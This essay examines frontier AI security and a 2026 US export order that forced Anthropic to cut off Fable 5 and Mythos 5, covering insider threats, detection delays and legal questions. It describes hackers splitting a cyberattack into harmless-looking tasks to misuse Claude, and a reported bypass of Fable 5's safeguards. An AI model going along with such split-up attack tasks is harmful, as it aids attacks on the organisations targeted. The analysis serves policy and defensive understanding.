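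On 9 October authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A hidden microphone can record conversations without a login, and the accused engineer already had a pass to the building. Anthropic's IPO filing lists similar risks, including people hired under false identities and outsiders pressuring employees to share secrets, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

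### The time it takes to notice

An intruder's total time inside is

*D* + *R*,

where *D* is the time until somebody notices and *R* is the time it then takes to cut off the access. Providers have made *R* short. OpenAI warns that logging out every device may take up to 30 minutes, for example. In the Mythos Preview case *D* was probably about 14 days, or 336 hours. An instant log-out in place of a 30-minute one would have shortened the group's access by only 0.15%, whereas an alarm on the first day would have cut it by more than 90%.

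A company that notices one bad account may also need days to trace the rest of the operation. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. They had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it identified them.

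An automated attack can do a lot in ten days. At its peak this one made thousands of requests, often several per second. An attack that kept up two requests a second would send about 173,000 in a day. But banning the first account immediately warns the attacker to move to the others, which may then take longer to find. The provider should stop the account at once if the attacker is about to break into a hospital, but a short delay to find the rest of the network may be justified if the attacker is only collecting answers to train another model.

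Nobody can take back what an intruder has already obtained. The hackers of 2025 used Claude to harvest user names and passwords, then used the valid ones to steal private data. Banning the hackers from Claude did not invalidate those passwords, so Anthropic also had to notify the affected organisations, which could change them.

Good records make this kind of repair possible. If the April group had asked Mythos Preview for flaws in Firefox, Anthropic could have read the answers in its logs and sent them to Mozilla, and each flaw would have lost much of its value once users installed the fix. No similar repair can undo the 16 million exchanges, because a model already trained on Claude's answers keeps what it learned.

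## The June 2026 order to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, two months after outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic cut off every user of two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within five hours of receiving a government order. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut out Americans too.

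### From release to restoration

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

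Axios reports that officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. At 1 p.m. Eastern Time, an Anthropic source said, the government phoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which it did not describe. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also reports the 90-minute deadline, citing a source on Anthropic's side.

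The written export order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Some reports, such as Business Today's *Anthropic had 90 minutes to restrict Claude Fable 5* (2026), present the 90 minutes as the time the order allowed, but that deadline would have passed at 2:30 p.m., before the written order arrived.

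The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some Mythos 5 users from the requirement. The exemption covered a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list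 at any time, and Fable 5 stayed off.

A further letter, dated 30 June, said a licence was "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Baran 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services on 1 July, more than 18 days after the shutdown, and said the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds would follow as quickly as possible.

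### When access counts as an export

Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rules call this a *deemed export*. For example, if a San Francisco company gives a controlled design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law can treat this as sending the design to India.

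Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relied on two powers. One, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS, Commerce's export-control agency, require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

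Lawyers disagreed about whether someone who only uses a model over a network has received any technology. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government's case is strongest for the weights, because they are the technology itself. A foreign employee at Anthropic who works directly with the weights therefore resembles the engineer with the design. Barring these employees could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

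An ordinary user never receives the model's weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government might reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The essay compares this to recovering source code from *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs. This is difficult but sometimes possible, yet the deemed-export rule exempts object code. The comparison is good, but companies have already copied from Claude on a scale that makes the risk more than theoretical.

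Rozenshtein describes a narrower theory, under which an individual answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This theory might justify stopping dangerous answers, but to justify stopping all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. The letter did not rely on individual answers.

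BIS's own past advice was awkward for the government, as it was with the later rule on rented chips. Its opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website in June, did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January the House of Representatives had voted 369–22 to give BIS power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The military-intelligence rule also names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to Canadians and Britons too.

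No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case therefore had not tested BIS's authority over remote access when BIS issued its November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

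### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic already kept its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, but blocking a country is easier than checking citizenship, because an internet address can indicate where a user is but not their nationality.

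Four days before the order, Anthropic had published a privacy policy that allowed it to ask some users for identity documents. The policy did not take effect until 8 July and covered only consumer accounts, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026). Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* notes that driver's licences in most states do not show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them, so the checks would not have reliably identified foreign nationals. Anthropic said the policy had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos.

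Foreign nationals were even harder to identify behind business accounts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that export controls could apply to API calls, internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passed prompts to the models. If the hospital's nightly scanner sent its code to Fable 5, Anthropic would see a valid credential for a program, but would not know that an analyst on a work visa read the results the next morning. If the hospital used Claude through a cloud company or a contractor's product, there would be another company between Anthropic and that analyst.

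The penalties also gave Anthropic a reason to shut the models down completely. It risked prosecution if it let in a foreign national by mistake, but the order set no penalty for turning away an American. Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check, so it blocked access for everyone.

### What a selective cut-off would need

To obey such an order selectively, a provider would have to establish each user's legal status, not just their nationality. The deemed-export rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents or to certain protected people, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*. A French citizen with a green card may therefore use a model that a French citizen on a student visa may not. A system that checked only passports would wrongly reject the green-card holder. The provider would also need to update its records if the student became a permanent resident.

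Every request would then have to include the result of that check. An employer could verify its staff and give eligible people separate credentials. Its software and cloud provider could then pass a signed statement of eligibility to Anthropic. The hospital would also need rules about who could read the scanner's report, since no eligible person is at the keyboard when the scanner runs. Anthropic could require audits, but it would largely have to trust the hospital to follow those rules.

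Even a fairly accurate check would make many mistakes on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose 200 million people applied, of whom 50 million were eligible. If the check wrongly rejected 1% of eligible applicants, it would shut out 500,000 people. If it wrongly accepted 0.1% of the 150 million others, it would let in 150,000.

All 200 million, including the people the order was never meant to affect, would have to hand over proof of identity and status. A provider that kept those records would hold passports, immigration papers and perhaps face scans alongside people's questions to a chatbot. Using a contractor would move the documents elsewhere but would not remove the privacy concern. Gizmodo reports that Discord abandoned an identity-checking plan with Persona, Anthropic's contractor, after researchers found that Persona was comparing users' biometric data with government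 watchlists.

Even a perfect nationality check would not reliably keep out spies, because a foreign intelligence service could hire an American, set up an American company or steal an American's login. The check would also stop a British bank's security team from using the models to defend the bank.

The government's partial release avoided most of these problems by approving organisations. Once an organisation was on the list, its foreign employees could also use Mythos 5, so nobody had to check its staff's nationalities. This was practical because only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos. Fable 5 had no such list, which may be part of why Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards.

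### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported, according to Business Today, that officials suspected a group with ties to China might already have accessed Mythos, but Semafor's report did not explain how.

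Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the company had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". An official said the administration was not treating other companies' models the same way because none had reached Mythos's level.

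In a statement that evening, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's later tests support this. The Amazon report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

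Anthropic also objected to the precedent. It argued that every provider's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so recalling a model whenever somebody found such a weakness would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a fair and transparent process.

The tests are good evidence that this bypass added little to what attackers could already do. They can't rule out a more serious bypass, and a government that had just received warnings from several companies could reasonably have wanted a pause to investigate. But banning foreign nationals was an odd response to weak safeguards, because an American criminal could use the same bypass.

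In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order came from an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Other departments that review export licences did not have to approve the letter.

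### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary programmers. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments Anthropic had made: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The word "circumstances" is broad enough to leave the company with little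 certainty.

Anthropic separately promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic would presumably have scored the June bypass low on the first two measures. A common scale could shorten such disputes, but governments would still have to decide what score justifies a recall.

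The order also affected developers it did not name. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for new models.

### A recall that reached every lawful user

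Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in one evening because it and its cloud partners controlled the machines that ran it. It could not have done so if the model's weights had been published. The recall did not affect competing models, however. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report.

The same central control left lawful users, most of whom were not suspected of any wrongdoing, with no notice, no practical appeal and no way to keep the models running. In the Pentagon dispute, officials had worried that Anthropic might cut off a government customer, whereas this time the government made Anthropic cut off everyone else. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe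 to develop its own AI.

A list of essential defenders, agreed in advance, would have spared some of them the two-week wait for Mythos 5. It would also have given the government a say over who counted as essential. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every program that depends on a particular model and arrange a substitute, which protects them to some extent. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, so if the hospital had set its scanner to switch to Opus when Fable 5 stopped responding, the scan would have run that Friday night on a weaker model. A scanner that could call only Fable 5 would have stopped until July or until somebody changed its settings.
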